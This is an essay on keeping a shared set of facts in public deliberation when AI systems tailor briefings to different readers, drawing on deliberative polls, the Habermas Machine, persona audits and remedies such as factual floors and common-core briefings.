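A shared baseline can also be wrong. Before federal votes, the Swiss government sends every household a booklet that explains the proposals and the arguments about them. In 2016, voters narrowly rejected a proposal on the taxation of married couples after the government had told them that the existing rules disadvantaged about 80,000 two-earner couples. The true figure was about 454,000, and in 2019 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote. The error reached everyone, but everyone could also see what the government had told them, so people could prove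 the error and challenge it in court. If voters had instead received several million private briefings, nobody could have shown what they had read.

These objections are reasons to let people amend the baseline, and a separate briefing can help them do that. The union might learn from its briefing that the village school would lose a quarter of its pupils if the farms closed, which is missing from the agency's ten findings. That point can influence the public argument only if the union shares it with the others.

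### The same page, or a look at the other one

Most of the theory requires mutual access, meaning that each person can see and question what the others rely on. Only Sunstein asks for some of the material to be identical. In practice, people may not use their access. Hausladen and colleagues note that learners often don't know what they have failed to understand, so they don't know what to ask.

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson reported an experiment that tested what happens when people do talk. Participants read one of two versions of an article about campaign finance reform. One version presented the reform as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to limit the influence of special interests. Some participants gave their opinions straight away. Others first discussed the issue in small groups, where either everyone had read the same version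 or members had read different ones.

Without discussion, people who read the two versions formed different opinions. The difference persisted when they talked with others who had read the same version, but disappeared when they talked in mixed groups. Druckman found much the same in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), which used problems that describe identical outcomes as gains or as losses, such as a programme that saves 200 of 600 people or lets 400 die. Mixed discussion greatly weakened the effect of the wording, and discussion among people who had seen the same wording weakened it less.

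If one citizen reads a council briefing that stresses safety and another reads a union briefing that stresses livelihoods, a conversation between them may undo most of the difference in emphasis. Citizens who talk only to people with the same briefing don't get this benefit, and they may be the majority. A system that fits its answers to a reader's job or politics will give similar briefings to people who already spend time together. Farmers, for example, will compare notes with other farmers, find that their briefings agree, and may reasonably but wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

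The result seems to conflict with the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups failed to pool what their members knew. The outcomes probably differ because of what people had to pass on. A frame is one simple idea that everyone who read the article has picked up, so someone in a mixed group is almost certain to voice it. Only one person may know a given fact in a hidden profile, and that person may not realise that it matters. Discussion should therefore correct for framing better than for the selection of facts, and it cannot recover the doubtful rainfall projections if no one's briefing mentioned them.

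Druckman and Nelson also found that framing effects faded quickly even without discussion, but that matters little to a council that reads its briefing an hour before it votes.

### How a deliberative poll builds a baseline

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people the same material and also make them talk to each other. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

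1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone sees any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing for balance and accuracy. The briefing gives arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. Moderators make sure that the arguments on both sides come up and keep their own views to themselves.
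4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. All the groups hear the answers together.
5. The participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

The vetting in step 2 resembles joint fact-finding in a negotiation, except that advisers do it on the participants' behalf. Step 4 makes the experts' answers common knowledge, because everyone hears them in the same room. It also lets participants influence the baseline by asking about things the briefing left out, although the organisers still choose the experts.

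The design is partly a response to Sunstein's "law of group polarization", which holds that discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. Members of such a group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to match their friends'. A balanced briefing and mixed groups address the one-sided arguments, and the confidential questionnaire addresses the pressure to conform.

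Citizens' assemblies use similar materials but ask their members for a joint recommendation. The one in British Columbia had about 160 members, who met over successive weekends. A longer process gives members time to request more evidence, but the need to agree puts social pressure on them. Deliberative polls never take a group vote for this reason.

The shared briefing seems to do little by itself. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that tested each part of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

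### America in One Room

The best-known American case, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters from across the country to a site near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered the same questions as the participants at about the same times but had no briefing or discussion.

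Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that majorities of the two parties were on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party had chosen opposite ends of the scale. The table gives average support for six of these proposals, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
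|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protections for immigrants brought to the US as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
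| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08, 7.94 | 3.49, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. They also disliked each other less. On a 0-to-100 scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. People who started with the most extreme opinions generally warmed the most.

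A single political slant in the briefings or among the experts wouldn't produce both shifts. Opinion on immigration moved clearly to the left, but on the minimum wage and the savings bonds, mainly Democrats moved, becoming less keen on their own side's proposals, partly because of the cost. The narrowing can't be an accident of choosing the most divisive proposals either, because the control group's answers hardly changed.

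The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarised. This fits Fishkin and colleagues' explanation that partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments on the most divisive questions. There would be less for deliberation to correct on questions where people already knew both sides.

The changes in opinion did not last well. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants eventually returned to their old views, though they remained more involved in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded, but that voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later. The fading is unsurprising, since participants had gone home to their usual news sources and friends.

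The experiment's main limitation as evidence about separately briefed citizens is that it tested several conditions together. Participants got vetted facts, a moderator, experts and several days with people they would never have met otherwise. No group went through the same weekend in Dallas after reading tailored briefings, so nobody knows how much of the effect depended on everyone having read the same briefing. Druckman's results suggest that the mixed groups may have mattered more than the shared briefing.

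Helena, the nonprofit that had convened the Dallas event with Stanford University, organised a smaller one in Philadelphia in June 2025. It followed the format of 160 earlier deliberative polls around the world, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that 175 Pennsylvanians answered the same 65 questions before and after the event.

Spotlight PA (2025) describes a small group that discussed whether voters should have to show identification. After about 15 minutes, its members agreed that this would be acceptable if nothing stopped people from getting an ID. They then realised they didn't know whether the cost of an ID might count as a poll tax, and decided to ask the experts. The discussion revealed a missing fact that someone reading a briefing alone can easily overlook.

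A later article by Spotlight PA (2025) reports that Democrats' support for requiring a photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship rose from under half to 57%. With 175 participants in all, that percentage probably represents fewer than a hundred people. The Inquirer also notes that most voters never encounter such a controlled setting.

### The case for tailoring

People can read identical words and understand different things. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) found that people understood and remembered passages from contracts better in plain language than in ordinary legal language with the same meaning. A follow-up the next year found the same for lawyers, which suggests that plain language doesn't only help weak readers. A town has a smaller shared baseline when only half of it can follow a single briefing than when it gets two versions that everyone can follow.

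Translation can also bring in people who would otherwise stay away. *Translating into Votes* (Hopkins 2011) compared places just above and just below the threshold at which American law requires election materials in Spanish. The materials raised turnout among citizens who spoke little English. In California, they also reduced support for a proposal to end bilingual education in heavily Spanish-speaking neighbourhoods. These effects on turnout and voting are a good reason to translate official material and to monitor who translates it.

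The Swiss booklet comes in four languages with the same content, which shows that this kind of tailoring is compatible with a common baseline. AI could extend this to many more languages and reading levels at little cost. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that language models translate between participants in real time and adjust the difficulty of the language to suit different levels of literacy or technical knowledge. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a fairly small model that researchers trained to predict which simplifications a sentence needs, so that people who don't write in a prestigious style can take part more easily.

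The format of the facts matters too. Hausladen and colleagues asked 200 people to act as citizens of a fictional city and vote on a street redesign based on a real plan in Lausanne. Everyone got the same facts about six subjects, such as parking and tree cover. Half the participants read a web page with pictures, and the other half watched narrated 360-degree videos that used an old memory technique, tying each fact to a landmark along the street.

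People who saw the videos remembered more. When they talked to two AI systems afterwards, they also named the project's beneficiaries more often and gave more positive feedback. The better recall is a clear benefit, but the positive feedback is a warning that a vivid presentation of the same facts may also be more flattering. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a park design, which found that an immersive display increased how much people recalled but did not make their memories more accurate or change the result of the residents' ballot.

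The experiment also suggests a way to give participants personal explanations without losing the facts they share. Participants first received a common set of facts, and then each of them talked to an AI. One AI answered factual questions and another encouraged reflection, and both drew on the same prepared material. Hausladen and colleagues did not test whether people who had prepared this way deliberated better with each other.

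Tailoring a briefing becomes a problem for deliberation when a change in wording hides a change in content. A caveat such as "the flood estimates rest on rainfall projections that could be well off" is harder to simplify than to delete, and a reader of the plain version can't tell whether it was simplified or deleted.

### One statement for the whole group

AI can also produce text that everyone in a group shares. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each discussion went as follows:

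1. Everyone privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system ran a simulated election to pick the best.
4. The members ranked several statements the system had produced in this way, then privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements that took the criticisms into account, and the members ranked those.

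To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one participant in each group as a mediator and offered a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had no round of criticism.

The effect on the groups is more interesting. Before the discussions, 23% of groups in the first of the main experiments were unanimous about which side they supported, and afterwards 39% were. In another experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and their groups ended up as divided as they had started. So access to the other members' views did not produce agreement until someone combined them into one text. The combining need not be done by AI, because views also converged when a human mediator's statement won. (This doesn't contradict Druckman, whose mixed groups lost the effect of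 a frame but did not have to agree.)

Unlike a tailored briefing, the procedure has a safeguard against omissions, because participants read the group statement and can criticize it if it leaves out their point. This appears to work. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

However, the opinions in the group's shared summary may rest on false beliefs. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population but left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Support for reducing the number of prisoners, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%, although nobody had given the participants any evidence about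 prisons. If each participant had arrived with a different AI briefing, the system would have blended whatever those briefings said.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas never said people should organise deliberation around consensus. On this view, the Habermas Machine may be misnamed, because it searches for the statement that participants will most agree with. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement and that members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. The older platform Pol.is avoids the issue by having people vote on each other's statements and showing everyone a map of where opinions divide.

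*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, which would unintentionally give them less influence. Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, though they were reacting to a description and might feel differently after trying one.

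*Habermolt* (2026) has AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that mediators like the Habermas Machine save time for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. That is true, but reading and answering each other is also how participants develop common ground. If the council's agent and the union's agent exchange all ten findings overnight, the agents will have a common baseline, but the councillors and farmers will know no more about each other than before.

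### One research service for a whole legislature

Legislatures have long used vetted briefings. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, works for both parties in both chambers, and its reports explain the options on an issue without recommending one. Every office can read the same report, and the public has been able to since 2018. In Britain, the House of Commons Library does similar work and publishes briefings before many debates.

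A CRS report therefore works as a public signal. A Republican who quotes one knows that Democrats can read the same page, and neither side can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. But offices may not read the report, and staff who are short of time may now ask Copilot for a summary. If two offices do this with different prompts, their members may learn different things from the same report.

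In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked Congress for an extra $5.4 million for a central AI platform. The Library would use it to develop models that analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service and help organise the Library's collections. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), the acting librarian, Robert Newlen, warned a House subcommittee that the Library and Congress would fall behind without the platform.

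Such a platform could strengthen or weaken the common baseline, because CRS writes both reports and confidential memos tailored to individual offices' questions. If AI helps analysts finish a report before a vote instead of after it, everyone benefits equally. If it mainly makes the memos easier to produce, offices will have less reason to read the report. Confidentiality lets a member ask a basic question without opponents finding out, but it also means that when two offices get different answers to the same question, neither will know unless one shows its memo to the other.

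## Ways to keep a common set of facts

A town that wants the council, the union and the ministry to work from the same facts can set out what every briefing must contain, give everyone the same text with personal additions, show readers what their version leaves out, or let them see each other's versions. Researchers have tested two remedies on language models, without involving human readers: a minimum set of facts, and a way to keep a user's history from distorting factual answers.

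### A minimum that every reader gets

A factual floor is a fixed set of relevant facts that every reader must receive, while tone and wording may vary. It addresses the simplest failure, a missing fact. Yousefi and colleagues tested a factual floor in the second round of their smoking audit by adding a system prompt, an instruction that a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user writes anything.

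Where relevant, the prompt required the model to name nicotine replacement products and prescription medicines, and to cover withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks in every answer. The model had to include drug names even if a user seemed young, and had to answer users rather than send them to an authority figure. However, it was not to recommend the drugs to pregnant users.

The table shows each model without and with the prompt. The age gap is the difference between the age groups that heard about prescription medicines most and least often. The fact counts leave out the question about pregnancy.

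| Model | Age gap, in points | Facts out of seven | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 32, then 7 | 4.10, then 4.66 | 194, then 248 |
| Claude Sonnet | 48, then 2 | 3.71, then 5.08 | 199, then 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43, then 2 | 5.01, then 5.14 | 1,117, then 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60, then 10 | 4.41, then 5.77 | 1,123, then 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67, then 5 | 4.86, then 6.05 | 453, then 347 |
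| Grok 4.3 | 45, then 10 | 6.14, then 5.53 | 622, then 296 |

The gap narrowed by 25 to 62 points. If GPT-5.5's answers vary independently, the chance that a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old both read about the medicines rises from 19% to 69%.

The effect on total facts was less predictable. Four models gave clearly more facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about as many as before, and Grok gave fewer. Grok's answers shrank by half, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the prompt included a request to mention them. An operator therefore has to test a floor on each model separately.

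Grok also named the medicines to adults 15 to 23 points less often than before. The pregnancy questions could account for most or all of this drop, so it is not necessarily levelling down. They made up a quarter of the questions, and Grok followed the exception for pregnancy by naming the drugs in only 12% of answers, down from 90%. That change alone would lower its overall rate by about 20 points.

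The prompt listed five of the seven facts that the researchers counted, so the results show that models can follow a list but are little evidence about facts that aren't on it. A floor of required facts can also remove other facts. Stopping cold turkey, which wasn't on the list, fell from 56% of Grok's answers to 4%, apparently because the prompt ruled out methods without good evidence.

The prompt did less to reduce differences based on expertise. Without it, five models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices, and the prompt narrowed that gap in only three of them. Its effect on expressed confidence was mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer hedging phrases (2.4 per answer instead of 3.9), while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet used slightly more. The minimum set of facts for the reservoir briefings should therefore include the uncertainty of the rainfall projections, rather than relying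 on each model to add that caveat.

### Who writes the list

An official panel of experts has already decided what adults should be told about smoking. Even so, Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the minimum set of facts should depend on age, because the panel does not recommend quit-smoking medicines for minors.

No such panel exists for the reservoir. If the AI company writes the list of common facts, it decides which facts count in every local dispute where people use its product. If the ministry writes it, the list may become a statement of the ministry's case. The agency's ten findings are a better start, but the union may think the agency left out the village school.

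The parties could instead each nominate two findings that the others must read. The council might choose the flood risk and the protected homes, the union the farm closures and the gap in compensation, and the ministry the total cost and the cheaper floodplain. They would only have to agree that each finding is accurate, which is easier than agreeing on how much it matters. In this example nobody nominates the rainfall projections, so the procedure needs a rule that any estimate on the list must include its uncertainty.

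When the parties dispute a fact, the common set of facts can include both claims and name who makes each one. Everyone would then at least know, for example, that the agency puts the new flood risk at 1 in 100 and the union's hydrologist puts it at 1 in 60. But this rewards a party that hires someone to dispute a settled figure. Joint fact-finding is a better defence against that, if the parties have months to spare.

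### A common core and a tailored annex

With a common core, everyone gets the same page, word for word, with a list of the people who received it, followed by a tailored annex. This fixes two problems with a floor of required facts: each model can still word those facts differently, and a reader can't tell which parts of her briefing the others received.

For the reservoir, the core could hold six findings: the flood risk, the homes, the total cost, the farm closures, the floodplain and the doubtful projections. The council's annex would add the town's share of the cost and the building time. The union's would add the flooded land and the compensation rules, and the ministry's would add the town's share and the compensation rules. The three briefings would then have six of the ten findings in common instead of one.

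The main drawback is that each briefing now has eight findings instead of five. If the parties won't read more than five, a core of three and an annex of two would still raise the overlap from 10% to 30%, but each reader would lose some of the findings chosen for her.

No experiment described here has compared this format with fully tailored briefings. Readers may skip the standard page and go straight to the part written for them. An annex can also lead readers to dismiss facts in the core without giving them new ones. For example, the union's annex might say that "critics have questioned" the flood estimates. A rule against commenting on the core would prevent this, but it would also stop annexes from explaining the core to people who find it hard to follow, which is one of the best uses of tailoring.

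### Showing readers what they missed

Cho and colleagues suggest an interface that compares what the summaries for different roles left out. They did not build one, but the extraction and inclusion steps from their Swiss experiment would supply most of the parts. For the original reservoir briefings, the result would look like this:

| Finding | Council | Union | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower flood risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
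| 1,400 homes protected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total cost | Yes | No | Yes |
| Town's share of the cost | Yes | No | No |
| 300 hectares flooded | No | Yes | No |
| Four farms closed | No | Yes | No |
| No compensation for lost income | No | Yes | No |
| Seven years to build | Yes | No | No |
| Cheaper floodplain option | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubtful rainfall projections | No | No | Yes |

The council's briefing could end with a line listing the five findings it left out, including the flooded farmland and the rainfall projections. This would take about thirty words, far fewer than explaining all five, and a councillor who wondered about the farm closures could ask about them.

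An AI system can show a council how its briefing probably differs from other parties' briefings without having access to theirs. The system writes its own versions for a farmers' union and a ministry, then compares them with the council's. This keeps the union's real briefing private, but the council learns only what the union has probably read. The comparison also doesn't create common knowledge, because the union doesn't know that the council has seen it.

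Showing readers what their briefing omits is harder with longer sources. A two-page briefing on a 300-page report omits hundreds of details, and a system that picks the important ones to show is selecting facts again. It could show only omitted facts that appear in another role's version, but it would then miss any fact that every version leaves out. Without the ministry's version, for example, the display would never mention the rainfall projections.

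Cho and colleagues also propose checking for omissions whenever one AI system hands its summary to another. If three summaries in a row each keep a random 80% of the findings, only 51% remain, so the check should compare each summary with the original report rather than the previous summary. They also advise against carrying an assumed role from one task to the next without saying so, because a clerk who asked for the farmers' point of view on Monday may want something else on Tuesday.

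### Keeping a reader's history out of factual answers

Stored history can make an AI's answers false as well as selective. Switching memory off prevents this but also removes useful information about the reader, such as which documents she has already read. Sun and colleagues developed a method designed to suppress the history only when it does harm.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The method works on one of these layers:

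1. The researchers compare how likely the correct answer looks at each layer with and without the user's history. They choose the layer where the history makes the most difference.
2. They train a simple classifier on two kinds of example, questions where the history spoiled a correct answer and questions that the model could answer only with the history. From the numbers at the chosen layer, the classifier estimates the probability p that the history is doing harm.
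3. If p is above a threshold, the method subtracts the history's effect. With h for the layer's numbers and v for the change that the history caused, the corrected numbers are h − v.
4. If p is below the threshold, the method makes a smaller adjustment, h + γ(p − 0.5)s. Here s is the direction from typical personal answers to typical factual ones, and γ sets the strength. When p is under one half, the adjustment favours the history.

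The test had 1,000 questions based on the histories of 500 users. Half needed the history, and half were general knowledge that should have the same answer for everyone. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it retrieved relevant parts of the history:

| Method | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| History always used | 35.6% | 8.8% |
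| Small adjustment only | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Full removal only | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Both, depending on p | 34.8% | 80.4% |

The combined version had the best average in all 12 pairings of three models with four ways of supplying the history. It also raised the accuracy of the simulated learners from the earlier experiment by 7.0% on average. Their accuracy had dropped by 10.5% when their teachers had the history.

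The 8.8% comes from a test that researchers built to study this kind of failure, using questions that required the model to combine several facts, so it is not an everyday error rate. The larger practical limit is that the method changes numbers inside the model, so a council that subscribes to ChatGPT cannot use it, although OpenAI could build something similar. The council can instead ask its factual questions in a new chat with memory off. It could also have one model draft the facts without any information about the reader, and a second model adapt the wording.

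The method also doesn't help with fact selection. The classifier learned from questions with one correct answer, such as "How many homes would the reservoir protect?" A request like "Tell me what matters about the reservoir" has many acceptable answers, so there is no single correct answer for the history to distort.

### Letting readers see one another's briefings

Milano and colleagues propose a remedy for targeted advertising, which they call a civic model, in which people would see parts of one another's personal contexts and of the regulator's work. A more common policy is to have a regulator or platform watch for harmful ads, which is expensive and lets the watcher decide what counts as harm.

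They suggest four routes, each with a rough equivalent for briefings. Advertisers could target less precisely, so that some people outside the intended audience see each ad. Similarly, a briefing system could add one finding chosen for somebody else. If it picked at random from the five findings missing from the council's briefing, the council would have a 20% chance of learning about the farm closures. A quota would require part of what people see to be untargeted, much like a common core. A ban on targeting would mean one briefing for everybody.

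The fourth route Milano and colleagues describe is to use technology to rebuild a shared public space. Their example is the Citizen Browser, a project by the news organisation The Markup that planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. They say Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds. They do not think any of the four routes would be enough alone, and they would keep an independent regulator.

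The European Union has made advertising archives compulsory for the largest platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, they must publish every ad they carry, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached, and keep the record for a year after the ad last ran. A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, adds labels, more detail on targeting and a central European archive.

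One drawback of these rules is that Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU, saying the new regulation was unworkable. A platform may also keep an archive that is of little use. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over shortcomings in its ad archive.

An archive of AI briefings would need to record each briefing's text and sources, the model and its version, the role in the prompt, and whether memory was on. It would also intrude much further than an ad archive, because companies want people to see their ads, while a prompt shows what the reader doesn't know and what she plans to do. Publishing the union's prompts could reveal the lowest compensation it would accept. Councillors who expected publication might stop asking basic questions, or ask them on a private account.

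Narrower versions would avoid some of this. A public body could file the factual part of any AI briefing it used for a formal decision and publish it after the vote. That would help people challenge the decision but would come too late for the debate. Or it could publish only a list of the briefing's findings before the debate. The union would then see that the council had not heard about the closures, and the council's strategy would stay private.

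Companies could also publish aggregate figures. Milano and colleagues point to a proposed statistic that shows how an AI system's outcomes differ between groups, and suggest adapting it to advertising. A version for briefings might show that the farm closures appeared in 90% of briefings written for farm organisations and 15% of those written for councils. Such figures don't expose any individual reader, but two particular negotiators couldn't use them to find out which facts their briefings share.

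### Audits by outsiders

Persona audits are easier to publish than real briefings because their invented readers have no privacy to protect. Regulators already use such audits; Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, has used online avatars that pose as children to see which ads they get.

An auditor could give a model the reservoir report and ask for a briefing while posing in turn as the council, the union and the ministry. If the model mentioned the closures to one persona 70% of the time and to another 50%, the auditor would need about 90 briefings per persona to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a penny a query, all three sets would cost less than three pounds. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 briefings per persona, or less than 12 pounds in total. The main expense would be having people read the briefings, which Yousefi and colleagues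 call the most important next step for their own audit.

Audits also go out of date. The smoking audit describes six models as they behaved in April and May 2026, and their developers can change them without telling anyone. A useful audit would have to be repeated regularly. It would also need longer conversations, since a one-line persona may not have the same effect as months of stored history.

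Cho and colleagues want developers to report in a model's documentation how far its summaries drift towards the reader's role. If large customers required this in their contracts, no new law would be necessary. The American government already uses its purchasing power similarly. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a July 2025 executive order that requires AI bought by federal agencies to show "ideological neutrality". Consistency between readers would be easier to measure than neutrality, because an auditor can compare two briefings without deciding where the political centre is.

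### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, added a section on memory and context in its October 2026 version. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using what it remembers against the risk that the information is out of date or misread. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and if they ask how the model used their context, it should tell them fully and accurately.

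*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage, which warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides" what they really want. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The council's briefing is a hard case because leaving out the farm closures may serve the councillor who asked for something short, but the people it harms are not in the conversation.

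These rules mainly protect the individual user from unwanted or careless tailoring. A 2025 version of the Spec came closer to requiring consistency between users, stating that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. Even a strict rule like that would not settle which facts to include in a briefing. Users can also override many of the defaults, so a union can still ask for a one-sided case. KIberblick also points out that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

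Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model's position to that of "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant" who serves people across political divides. Claude is meant to give balanced information on contested questions and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Rules are easier for outsiders to test, but a model with good judgment might handle cases the rules don't cover.

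Both companies have published tests of political bias. OpenAI's 2025 test had about 500 questions, with each topic worded in five ways, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed political bias, but most ChatGPT answers had nothing to do with politics. According to the article that Briefly republished, OpenAI never defines bias and mostly measures whether ChatGPT sounds opinionated, repeats a user's emotional language or covers only one side.

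Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and a Claude model judged whether both sides got equally good help. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are now old. OpenAI has since published a broader set of tests for how well its models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

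Neither political test measures whether two readers get the same facts. Anthropic's test can pair requests for opposite arguments, and two answers that share no facts can get full marks if they are equally thorough. The council's and the union's original briefings might do well on such a test. To measure common ground, a company could reuse the same pairs but ask for a summary of one source instead of an argument, then count the facts that both answers include.

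### Which remedy for which failure

Most of these remedies repair one failure and leave others alone.

| Failure | Most direct remedy | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A party never receives a relevant fact | A factual floor, or a list of omissions | Facts that nobody thought to list |
| Parties read the same fact with different wording or certainty | A common core in identical words | Different interpretations of the same words |
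| A reader's history makes an answer false | Memory off, or a correction inside the model | Uneven selection of true facts |
| Nobody knows what the others have read | A common core with named recipients, or published lists of findings | People who don't read them |
| A model treats groups differently without anyone noticing | Repeated persona audits | Effects of long personal histories |
| Everyone receives the same mistake | A second summary, written independently | Mistakes in the source |

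A floor, meaning a list of findings every briefing must include, can put the floodplain in both the union's and the ministry's briefings without either knowing that the other has read about it. Publishing the floor helps because everyone can see what every briefing is supposed to contain. But models don't follow such lists perfectly. If a model includes each required finding 95% of the time, there is only about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) that three briefings will all contain all six findings on a list. Printing the six findings on a common page is more reliable, and the page takes only a couple of minutes to read aloud at the start of the meeting.

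Errors on a single common page are harder to notice because the parties have nothing to compare it with. Suppose that an AI summary misstates the number of protected homes 5% of the time. With three independent briefings, there is a 14% chance that at least one party gets a wrong number, but almost no chance that all three do, and they may notice when their numbers disagree. A common page lowers the chance of a mistake to 5%, but any mistake reaches everyone. The town can get most of both advantages by having a second model, or preferably a person, summarise the report separately, and checking every difference against the report before the page goes out.
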